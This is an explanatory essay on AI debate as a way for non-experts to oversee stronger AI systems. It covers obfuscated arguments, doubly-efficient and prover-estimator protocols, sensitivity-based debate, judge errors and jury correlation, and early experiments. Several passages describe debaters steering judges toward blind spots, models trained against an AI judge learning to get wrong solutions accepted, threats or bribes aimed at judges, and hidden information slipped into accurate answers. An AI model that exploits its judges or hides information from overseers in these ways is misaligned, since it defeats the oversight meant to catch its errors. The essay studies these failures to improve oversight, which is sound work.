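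A dermatologist who has examined 10,000 moles might say that a particular one looks malignant. To defend her judgment in a debate, she could claim to have been right about 9,200 of them, 4,650 in the first half of her career and 4,550 in the second. Her opponent could then dispute one of the counts, as Bob does with primes. But she never kept a record of her results, and she has forgotten most of the cases. Barnes told Filan that AI models have the same difficulty. A model may have learned a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training, but it won't have a record of how well the rule did on each piece of data.

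Barnes added that a lot of human argument also rests on intuitions that people have without knowing where they came from. A debate may therefore favour an expert who can explain their reasons over a better one who can't. Irving and colleagues had a related worry. The judge in the category theory example could follow the inference because it was mechanical, but people often reason with complex concepts that nobody knows how to turn into explicit rules. In those cases the judge has no procedure for checking the reasoning.

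Checking an expert's track record, as Goldman suggests, suits this kind of knowledge better than debate does. Biopsies show whether the dermatologist was right, so a novice can count her correct diagnoses without understanding how she recognises a malignant mole. Track records don't help with questions whose answers become known too late or never.

### Restricting the arguments

Giving Bob more time would settle some of these disputes, because he may find a better answer that Alice has overlooked. But a thousand times as much computing power would still not be nearly enough to factor RSA-2048.

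Another response is to allow only arguments whose flaws an honest opponent could find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 papers support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so her opponent Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. If she says that 50 do, a single error could overturn the claim, and Bob may have to check all 50. The paper's remedy is to let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

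This restriction also excludes some correct arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept the same limitation in their own protocol, and think people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends precisely on many imprecise judgements. That seems right for a review of drug trials, but is less convincing for a long mathematical proof or a tax law, where one wrong line can change the conclusion. Still, a novice may be much better off rejecting some true claims than accepting false ones.

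### Trusting a record of finding flaws

A judge could also consider how good Bob is at finding mistakes. Suppose somebody planted one mistake in each of 100 similar arguments, and Bob found 95 of them. If he then tries hard and finds none in Alice's argument, a judge who was 50% confident that it was sound should now be about 95% confident. Bob could no longer win just by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere. If he had found only two of the 100, the judge would learn almost nothing from his failure to find one in Alice's argument.

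*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar test of Alice. In the RSA debate, Bob could multiply two primes he has chosen and ask a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Bob knows the answer, so he can catch her if she claims knowledge she doesn't have.

Planting test questions works only if Alice cannot tell them from real ones. She could also answer that she doesn't know, which should count against her only if the test is about as hard as the question in dispute, and the researchers do not know how to make this similarity precise. Some questions cannot be planted at all. For example, a cryptographic hash function turns any text into a scrambled code, and it is extremely hard to find a text that produces a particular code, such as all zeros. Making up a question of this kind with a known answer is as hard as solving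 one.

Planting mistakes is more practical with human experts. A journal could insert known errors into manuscripts and count how many each referee catches. But somebody has to think of the errors, and planted errors may be easier to find than those in an obfuscated argument. A referee who catches every altered figure in a paper on icebergs may still be unable to say which of 30 plausible claims about buoyancy is false.

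## Debate rules for experts with limited computing power

A debate can't protect a novice if the honest expert can win only by finding a flaw that nobody can find. Computer scientists have looked for rules that let the honest side win with a realistic amount of work. One approach allows only arguments that both debaters can read in full, and another lets the honest debater win without locating the flaw. The protocols below all treat human judgement as an oracle, which the parties can consult without seeing how it reaches its answers.

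### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed rules for a claim that a long computation gives the answer "yes", where some of the steps are human judgements:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier results it depends on.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person if it is a matter of judgement.

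If Alice's claim is false, at least one of her results doesn't follow from the results it depends on. Bob finds it by doing the computation himself, which takes him about as long as it took her. If her claim is true, all her results are correct, so Bob's objection fails whichever step he names. Either way, the judge needs at most one human judgement, however long the computation is. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, because computing power doesn't change whether a step is correct.

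Alice can't use the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 under these rules. To show by trial division that the number has no factor below X, she would have to write down around 10³⁰⁸ divisions. Bob can show that the number is composite with a test that takes only a few thousand multiplications, so he can write it out in full.

The drawback is that Alice has to write out the entire argument in steps that a person could check, although Bob will dispute only one of them. This is like asking a programmer to document how and why every piece of a program works, thoroughly enough to answer every plausible objection in advance. The argument has to be short enough to write out because Bob has to check all of it. If it were longer, he would again have to search for a flaw he might never find. The protocol therefore stays within the limit that Barnes and Christiano described, covering claims in NP and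 MA, with human judgements allowed as steps.

The honest debaters also have to predict what a person would say at each step, since nobody asks a person about the steps that Bob doesn't challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may overestimate what AI systems can do.

In return, the protocol can handle arguments that a single error would ruin, because Bob reads every page and can point to the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have in mind laws and contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

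### When people give different answers

If we asked 20 methodologists whether a study has a clear flaw, perhaps 15 would say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have a second version of the protocol for oracles that behave this way, answering "yes" to each question with a probability fixed for that question.

At each step, Alice now has to state that probability, say 0.75. She and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43. Since 0.43 is below 0.75, they record a "yes" and go on to the next step. Neither can steer the result if the other's number is random. Bob can stop the debate at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then puts that question to many people, and Alice loses if the share who say yes is too far from her figure. If Bob never stops her, the judge accepts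 the computation's final answer.

Small errors in the probabilities can add up, so the protocol needs a limit on their effect. A computation is *K-Lipschitz* if shifting every probability by at most δ shifts the chance of a final "yes" by at most *K* times δ. Suppose a conclusion requires all 1,000 judgements to be "yes", and each is certain to be. If every probability drops to 0.999, the chance of a final "yes" falls to 37%, and *K* is about 1,000. If the conclusion instead requires only a majority, and each judgement is "yes" 90% of the time, the chance of a final "yes" changes little until the probabilities get close to one half, and *K* is less than 3.

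The number of people the judge has to ask grows with the square of *K* but not with the length of the argument. Even for *K* = 1, the judge in the proof collects about 20 million answers to check whether Alice's figure is off by more than about 1 in 600, though presumably nobody tried to make this number small. By comparison, about 70 answers would normally be enough to estimate a share near 75% to within ten percentage points. An honest debater is guaranteed only a three-in-five chance of winning, so the parties have to repeat the debate and take the majority verdict.

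Because the judge can't demand exact probabilities, Alice has some freedom in what she reports. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use this freedom to convey information unrelated to the question. Suppose they debate whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and Alice can prove it in several ways. She chooses evidence that also hints that the owners neglected maintenance. The verdict is correct and her statements are accurate, so Bob has nothing to dispute.

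In the formal version, Alice shades her probabilities slightly, in a direction that depends on the hidden matter. If the shading is small enough, it hardly affects her chance of winning, but over many steps the transcript can reveal a lot about the hidden matter. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object when her figures are off in the same direction over many recent steps, even if no single figure is far enough off to dispute. This gives the judge more work and restricts only this kind of shading.

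Holland and colleagues measure how much someone *could* learn from the transcript. A judge might not notice the hint, so their theorem doesn't show that Alice can change what the judge believes about the owners. The bridge example is still a fair warning to novices, since an expert who gives only true answers can choose which truths the novice hears.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Writing everything out gives up much of the appeal of debate, which is that the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *prover-estimator debate*, which keeps this feature but changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

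1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They split that sub-claim in the same way, and so on for a fixed number of rounds. A person settles the last one.

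Alice gains if Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named and loses if it is wrong in the other direction, in proportion to the size of the error. The error is measured against the probabilities Bob gives next or, in the last round, against the human answer. The stakes rise each round, so if Bob lies consistently at first, an honest Alice can win back her losses once he contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him. She also receives a small reward at the start if Bob's opening probability agrees with her answer.

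Suppose Alice splits a false claim into 100 sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where it is true and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing. She would do no better by saying "too high". Bob can therefore defeat this obfuscated argument by admitting that he doesn't know where the flaw is.

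### Stability

Bob could give the same figures dishonestly. Suppose all 100 sub-claims are true. He says that exactly one is false, which amounts to denying Alice's true claim outright, yet each of his probabilities is off by only 0.01. An honest Alice can't gain much by pointing out such small errors.

The protocol therefore protects honest provers only if their arguments are *stable*. A split is *r*-stable if, when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of error, those errors have at most an *r* times ε chance of overturning the conclusion, no matter how they depend on one another. The split into 100 sub-claims is only 100-stable, because a 1% chance of error in each sub-claim can be enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty.

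Suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. In this split, which is 4-stable, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim. If Bob denies the claim, he must give at least one of those studies a 25% chance or more of being wrong. Alice can pick that study and gain substantially.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally defined stability using the conditional probability of each sub-claim given the answers to others, which caused an error in their main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability of each sub-claim.

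### What the guarantee covers

If Alice is honest, knows the answers to her sub-claims and gives an *r*-stable argument, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/*r*ᵈ⁺¹ of the last round's stake after *d* rounds of splitting, whatever Bob does. With *r* = 4 and *d* = 3, that is at least 1/256 of the stake. If she sometimes lies, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, so she does better by being honest, but only slightly.

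The guarantee holds on average over many questions. That may be enough for a developer who trains an AI model on thousands of them, but it is much less useful to a patient with one diagnosis, because a false answer may do well on a particular question.

The protocol also depends on Bob having abilities similar to Alice's. When asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the protocol needs some assurance that Bob knows what Alice knows.

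Bob's work grows roughly as 8 to the power of the number of sub-claims in a split, because he has to consider every combination of true and false. This factor is about a billion for 10 sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99. The proof also constructs his strategy by a method that nobody could run, because the method has to consult the right answers along the way. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy exists, but not that training will find it.

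In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as the prover and estimator in debates over questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate, the prover's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

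These results are weak evidence against the protocol, and Guan and Hou don't consider them a refutation. Their models were too small to split a claim sensibly, and the debates were too shallow to test obfuscated arguments. They argue, however, that scale is only part of the problem, because rewards that favour honesty in theory may give a model too little to learn from in practice.

### Does it dispose of obfuscated arguments?

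The protocol appeared under the title *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain account of the work, Beth Barnes called that title "a bit misleading". Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think the work should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because it doesn't solve the examples that first raised the issue.

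Barnes argues that completeness was always the difficulty, since a judge can get soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Many of the honest arguments in the physics debates may have been of this kind. Irving agreed with this assessment.

This criticism seems right, but unlike simply rejecting suspicious arguments, the protocol gives a precise condition under which an honest expert can still win, and Bob can apply it without finding the flaw. How useful that is depends on how often experts can meet the condition. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.

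Using the older definition, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported in June 2025 that a stable argument exists whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence for the simplest claims. Alice must also be able to answer the sub-claims. Irving pointed out that without this requirement, she could make almost any argument stable by turning it into polynomials, much as arithmetization does, but she would then have to defend values she couldn't compute.

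### A number for how thinly errors can spread

In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* introduced a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. It uses a number called *fractional block sensitivity*, which is the smallest *r* for which a split is *r*-stable.

The sensitivity depends on Alice's answers to the sub-claims and the rule that combines them into a conclusion. A set of sub-claims is *critical* if changing all the answers in it would reverse the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every critical set must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight, across all sub-claims, that meets these conditions.

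In the earlier example, the rule is a majority vote and Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim. It would take 17 errors to reverse the conclusion, so a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers is enough. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. When two thirds of the papers support the claim, the total approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

If the rule is instead that all *n* sub-claims must be true (a logical AND), changing any one answer reverses the conclusion, so a liar needs to hide only one error among true statements. Each sub-claim therefore needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is *n*.

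The parties agree beforehand on the combining rule, a limit *r* on the sensitivity and a number of levels *d*. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. She loses if her answers don't lead to her claim under the rule.
2. Bob works out the sensitivity. If it is above *r*, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
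4. After *d* levels, a person judges the last sub-claim.

If Alice's claim is true and she has a suitable argument, she wins every time by telling the truth. If it is false, Bob catches her with probability at least 1/*r*ᵈ, whatever she does. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the claim Alice is defending is false. Correcting all her wrong answers would reverse her conclusion, so the set of wrong answers is critical.
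2. The weights in that set therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most *r*.
3. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*r*, and Alice then has another false claim to defend.
4. The same holds at each of the *d* levels, whatever happened before. The probability that the last sub-claim is one she answered wrongly, or that she has already lost by breaking a rule, is at least 1/*r* multiplied by itself *d* times.

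Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on the answers, without knowing which ones are wrong. That is much easier than judging whether 66 papers are sound. He can work out the weights for a majority vote on paper, but an irregular rule for 99 sub-claims could have an enormous number of critical sets to consider.

Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this one holds for each individual question. Bob can also use the same strategy against every Alice.

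### From 970,299 questions to 293

Suppose an argument has three levels, each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, and the sensitivity limit is 4. The full argument ends in 99³ = 970,299 simple questions. One run catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, so the chance that *k* runs all miss it is at most (63/64)ᵏ. This falls below 1% at *k* = 293. Since an honest Alice wins every run, the judge can reject her claim as soon as she loses one.

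The different protocols divide the work on this argument in very different ways:

| Protocol | What Alice writes | What Bob does | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient | All 970,299 answers, and how they combine | Checks all of them | 1 |
| Prover-estimator | 297 sub-claims per debate | Gives probabilities for 99 linked sub-claims at a time | 1 per debate, over many debates |
| Sensitivity-based | 297 sub-claims per run | Works out weights and picks at random | 293 |

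If every sub-claim had to be true, the sensitivity would be 99 and the judge would catch a liar in only one run out of 970,299. The judge would need about 4.5 million runs for 99% confidence, so checking every question once would be quicker.

The number of levels matters as much as the sensitivity. The obfuscated argument about RSA-2048 splits a range into two parts that must both be free of factors, so each split has a sensitivity of only 2. But the debate may need about 1,024 splits, in which case Bob's chance of catching the lie would be about 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. With a sensitivity of 4, even ten levels would require nearly five million runs.

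### Why better rules won't help much

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that this number of human answers is close to the lowest possible. Suppose the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different and every split has a sensitivity of at least *r*. To be right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2ε) × *r*ᵈ answers from the human oracle. For *r* = 4, *d* = 3 and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63 answers. The protocol's 293 is less than five times as many.

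The reason is that, whatever plan Bob and the judge use to choose their *m* questions, some set of errors reverses the conclusion but has at most an *m*/*r*ᵈ chance of being detected. If their questions miss every error in that set, they can't tell a true claim from a false one. This holds even if Bob is honest and both he and the judge can see the whole argument.

The bound includes Bob's consultations as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate reduces the judge's consultations to one, but Bob then has to know the answers to all the other questions.

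Alice may still get around the limit by finding a less sensitive argument for the same claim, and a future protocol may get around it by exploiting limits on her computing power. The proof also assumes that human judgement is a black box. The sum-check protocol shows how much a verifier can gain by looking inside a black box, but doing so here would require something like the code for human judgement.

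### Chains and overlapping evidence

For human experts, the condition roughly separates arguments that a critic can check by sampling from arguments that the critic has to read in full. Suppose a cardiologist says that a drug works because 66 of 99 trials support it. A sceptical colleague who has never read the trials can pick a few of the 66 at random and ask her to defend each one. If most of the 99 don't support the drug, she must be wrong about at least a quarter of the 66, so a small sample will probably include a mistake. If she had claimed only a bare majority, she might be wrong about just one trial, which the sample would probably miss. Sampling also fails for a lawyer who says that a contract is safe because each of its 1,000 clauses is safe, or for a mathematician with a thousand-step proof, because a single error can undermine the whole argument.

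Redundancy has to extend to the individual steps. Suppose an expert has three separate derivations of a result, and any two would be enough. This split has a sensitivity of only 1.5. But if each derivation is a chain of 30 steps, the next split has a sensitivity of 30, and the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is 1 in 45, compared with 1 in 30 for a single chain. The extra derivations don't make a liar easier to catch, though they do protect against an honest slip in one of them.

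A case can also be easy to check without any redundancy. If a conclusion depends entirely on one large trial and everyone can see that it does, the sensitivity is 1, because Bob can put all the weight on that trial. A chain of three claims has a sensitivity of 3, which is also manageable. This requirement is less strict than the robustness condition for a single prover, under which the conclusion has to survive an error in *any* small fraction of the answers.

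The novice judge still has to accept the rule that combines the evidence. "The drug works if most trials find that it does" is a poor rule if the trials all relied on the same faulty measurements. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. Bob can easily find a shared fault, since any trial he picks will have it. But if the judge can't recognise the fault, or the rule depends only on what the trials concluded, Alice will win.

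Many real cases mix the two kinds of reasoning. A drug's approval may depend on dozens of trials and also on one statistical theorem that has to be exactly right. For such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the experts prove the mathematical sub-claims in a language such as Lean and debate only those that need human judgement.

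## How a judge's errors on single steps add up

The rules in the last section require from one to several hundred human judgements, and most of the guarantees assume that every judgement is correct. A judge who thinks that 91 is prime, for example, breaks that assumption. How much harm an error does depends on the kind of error and on who chooses the questions.

A *random slip* is a mistake that the judge might not repeat, such as misreading a 3 as an 8. A *systematic error* is one that the judge makes every time the same question comes up, such as thinking that 91 is prime. Asking the same judge again helps with random slips but not with systematic errors.

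### Reading an argument from start to finish

Suppose a novice reads an argument of *n* steps without the help of a debate, and misjudges each step with probability *p*, independently of the others. As with the auditor's invoices, the probabilities multiply, so the novice judges every step correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a novice has a 1% chance of misjudging each step, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one mistake is 18% over 20 steps and 63% over 100. To keep it below 5% over 100 steps, the novice could misjudge only about one step in 2,000. If mistakes tend to cluster, for instance on days when the novice is tired, the probability is lower for the same error rate. It can never exceed the number of steps times the error rate, which is 20% for 20 steps at 1%.

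A novice who rejects an argument as soon as one step looks wrong would reject 63% of sound arguments with 100 steps. The same novice would accept an argument with one faulty step less than 1% of the time, because they would have to miss that step. Their errors therefore mostly reduce completeness. But a novice who learns that most of their objections are false alarms may start to ignore them, and then faulty steps will get through too.

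A novice can also judge every step correctly and still be wrong about whether the steps support the conclusion. Suppose Alice says that a surgeon has done 500 operations and that 495 of the patients recovered fully. Both claims are true, but they are weak evidence of the surgeon's skill at heart surgery if nearly all the operations were on ingrown toenails. Bob can't win by attacking either claim. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their physics debates, and added a question to each round about which overall answer is better given the answers so far, which lets Bob dispute the inference.

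Judges can misunderstand what the debate is about. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes an informal debate about whether two complexity classes are probably equal. The layperson judging it misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater could easily have cleared this up, but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In a second debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

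### What changes in a debate

In a debate, the judge rules only on the last disputed step. If the judge slips at random on 1% of questions and the debaters play well, the verdict is wrong 1% of the time, whether the debate has four choices or 40. (In the prime debate the judge also has to check some additions, but a calculator can do that.)

Errors compound again if the judge has to rule on many runs. One example in the last section needed 293 judgements, and the judge rejected Alice's claim as soon as she lost one. If the judge is wrong in 1% of judgements, an honest Alice has about a 5% chance of winning all 293. The judge could instead count her losses. An honest Alice would lose about 1% of runs and a liar at least 2.5%, but the judge would need more than 1,500 judgements to tell these rates apart with 99% reliability.

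Systematic errors are more dangerous because the debaters choose which step the judge checks. We saw that Alice can win with a false count of 26 primes up to 100 if the judge is right about 99 of the numbers but thinks 91 is prime. Bob can use the same mistake against a true claim. If Alice correctly says 25, he keeps picking the half that contains 91 until only 91 is left. Alice then says, truthfully, that 91 isn't prime, and the judge rules against her.

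The formula for compounding therefore applies again, but *n* is now the number of possible endings to the debate. Suppose the judge has blind spots for one question in a million, scattered at random. A debate with 20 two-way choices has about a million possible endings, so there is a 65% chance that at least one is a blind spot. With 30 choices there are about a billion, and a blind spot is practically certain. Extra choices hardly add to the judge's work, but they give a liar who knows the judge's weaknesses more endings to steer toward.

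Irving and colleagues saw this kind of selection in their game with handwritten digits, where the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, its mistakes were spread over many pairs of digits. When debaters chose the pixels, the successful lies were concentrated on 8s and 9s, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The rules probably caused this. Debaters could reveal only the white parts of the image, so an honest debater could not show a black spot where an 8 would have been white. Better rules may therefore remove some blind spots.

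A liar can learn a judge's weaknesses through training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge, which had no answer key, accepted their solutions. With one mid-sized judge, the acceptance rate for a model's solutions to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a smaller judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less, but even the best of the main judges accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

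Wang's experiment had no opponent to argue the other side, and a good one would have pointed out the faulty sum. An opponent helps less when the judge won't accept the correction. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) predicts that training AI debaters will teach them to exploit the judge unless the developers restrict what they can do. The judge's weakness need not be a gap in knowledge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out that debaters could try bribes or threats, which work as long as the judge believes them, even if the debaters could never carry them out.

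### More judges

If one judge is right 80% of the time, a majority of three independent judges is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If five judges each have an 80% chance of being right and err independently, their majority is right 94.2% of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which also shows that a majority does worse than a single judge when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

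The calculation assumes that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this assumption on AI judges that had to pick the better of two answers. They found that a jury's size matters less than how strongly its members' errors are correlated. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are always all right or all wrong together. For juries of repeated votes by one model, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

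Applying their formula to judges who are right 80% of the time gives these figures:

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 80.7% |

Mixing different models didn't make the errors independent either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the majority vote of nine AI judges was right 72% of the time, when independent errors would have given about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a jury of three other models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases where one judge had been confidently wrong.

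Human judges may be less alike than this, but they also share some errors. For example, people who learned their multiplication tables only up to 12 × 12 have the same reason to mistake 91 for a prime, since those tables don't include 7 × 13.

If a liar can steer a debate toward harder questions, a larger jury can be right less often than a single judge. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on seven questions in ten and 45% of the time on the other three, for an average of 80%. On a random mix of questions, three judges who vote independently are right 82% of the time, but a very large jury is right only 70% of the time because it gets almost all of the harder questions wrong. If the liar can always steer the debate to a harder question, one judge is right 45% of the time, three judges are right 43% of the time, and a very large jury is almost never right.

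Adding judges helps more when their mistakes differ. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a theoretical argument by Voudouris and colleagues that diverse juries may reduce the risk from systematic errors. Irving and colleagues suggest giving more weight to better judges and identifying questions that people can't judge confidently. For example, a panel that knows it is bad at recognising primes can use a calculator.

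### Letting Bob overrule the judge

Often we know that a judge makes few errors, but not on which questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a debate rule for this case. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own, but only on a small fraction ε of questions. If the judge's errors are no more common than that, an honest Bob can correct them. A dishonest Bob can also replace correct answers, so Alice can win only with an argument that is robust to that many errors. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

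Suppose Bob may overrule the judge on one number out of the 100. If Alice claims 26 primes, he corrects the judge about 91 and wins. But if she claims 25, he can say that 97 isn't prime, and she loses although she is right. She can still defend a claim of between 20 and 30, because changing one answer can't move the count from 25 to outside that range.

Before the debate starts, Bob has to decide which answers he will overrule, and the full list could be far too long to write down. Instead, UK AISI would ask a saved copy of Bob about each answer, as in cross-examination. Asking the copy about a random sample of questions would also show whether Bob is staying within his limit.

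Deciding which questions the limit should apply to is harder. A judge who is wrong about 0.1% of the questions people normally ask may be wrong about most of the strange questions that trained debaters come up with. If the limit is 0.1% of ordinary questions, a dispute about an unusual subject may fall entirely within it, and Bob could then overrule every answer that matters. A commenter on the proposal raised this objection and asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody knows. The reply was that a team of experts with more time could check a sample of the judge's answers, or developers could raise ε until debates stopped being useful, then lower it a little. The second method sets ε near the highest error rate at which debates are still useful, but the judge's actual error rate may be higher.

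### Judges who see only part of a debate

A judge may also go wrong by losing track of a long debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In theory this is enough, and DEBATE = PSPACE still holds if each statement can be polynomially long. An amateur can judge a game of Go in the same way, by checking that each move is legal and then looking at the final score.

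A partial view works in the prime debate because each statement contains everything the judge needs for the next one. People's arguments are rarely structured this way. Suppose statement 4 is that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and statement 70 is that the patient should take amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin. A judge who has forgotten statement 4 will see nothing wrong. Bob has to quote it, and the judge has to be able to check the quotation. A partial view gives the judge fewer chances to make a mistake, but makes the judge depend on Bob's memory as well as his skill. Irving and colleagues suspect that people who judge this way may make more errors.

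### When the last step is too close to call

Debate keeps errors from compounding only if the last step is easier to judge than the whole dispute. The last step may not be easier if Bob can't locate the flaw. If he has to give each claim a probability, as in prover-estimator debate, and knows only that one of 25 claims is false, he can do no better than give each a 96% chance of being true. The debaters then disagree by only four percentage points about any one claim, though they disagree completely about the conclusion.

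A dishonest debater can dilute a dispute in the same way. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out, the debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. This is why their judges often needed to be at least 99% confident. The team used a logarithmic rule to score debaters on how closely their probabilities matched the judge's. Under this rule, a debater who says 99.9% beats one who says 96% only if the judge's confidence is above about 98.9%.

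Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect this of a judge. Someone who misjudges 2% of such claims should not be 99% confident in them, even though being right 98% of the time would be excellent in most settings. Testing whether a judge is this good is also laborious. It takes about 260 test questions with known answers to distinguish a judge who is right 99% of the time from one who is right 96% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way.

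### A threshold of competence

Irving and colleagues inferred from DEBATE = PSPACE that, above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what a debate can settle. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* develops this into a hypothesis that debate is an amplifier. Biased judges who are willing to change their minds when someone exposes the bias would reach better verdicts than they would alone. Judges who welcome arguments that flatter their biases would reach worse ones, because the debaters would learn to supply such arguments. Debate would then work only for judges above a certain threshold.

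The paper calls this only an intuition. The region between success and failure could be very wide, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them. Nobody knew whether people were above the threshold. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* did not settle how much worse debate performs when a judge departs from the ideal at some steps.

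In a simple model with perfect debaters and independent jurors, the accuracy threshold applies to each question where the debate could end, not to the average across questions. If each juror is right more than half the time on every one of these questions, the honest side can always reach a last step where the truth favours it, and a large enough jury will probably rule correctly. If the jurors are usually wrong on even one question, and a liar can force the debate to end there, the liar will probably win.

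The number of jurors needed rises sharply as their accuracy falls toward 50%. If the jurors are right 60% of the time on their worst question, it takes about 130 of them to reach a correct verdict 99% of the time. If they are right 51% of the time, it takes about 13,500. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal how accurate jurors are on their worst question. A judge with a blind spot for one question in a million has a 99.9% chance of not encountering it in 1,000 randomly chosen questions, so a useful test needs someone who is trying to make the judge fail.

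## Experiments with fallible judges

Few experiments on debate have tried to find the questions on which a judge does worst. Most measure how often judges reach the right verdict on ordinary questions whose answers the experimenters know, usually with one debater assigned to defend a false answer. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Because the experimenters assign the adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who believed every adviser would be right 50% of the time. Beating consultancy is therefore a modest achievement, and it doesn't show that debate is better than one honest adviser.

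### Hidden pixels and hidden stories

The first test was the handwritten-digit game that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. In the debate version, an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit before the first pixel was chosen. The honest debater beat every possible lie on 88.9% of the images, but won only 74.4% of the time when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

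Both debaters chose their pixels by searching thousands of continuations, knowing fully how the judge would respond. This is close to the optimal play that the theorem assumes, but neither debater could lie about a pixel, and the judge did not have to follow any arguments. Some of the improvement may also have come simply from having an honest debater choose half the pixels.

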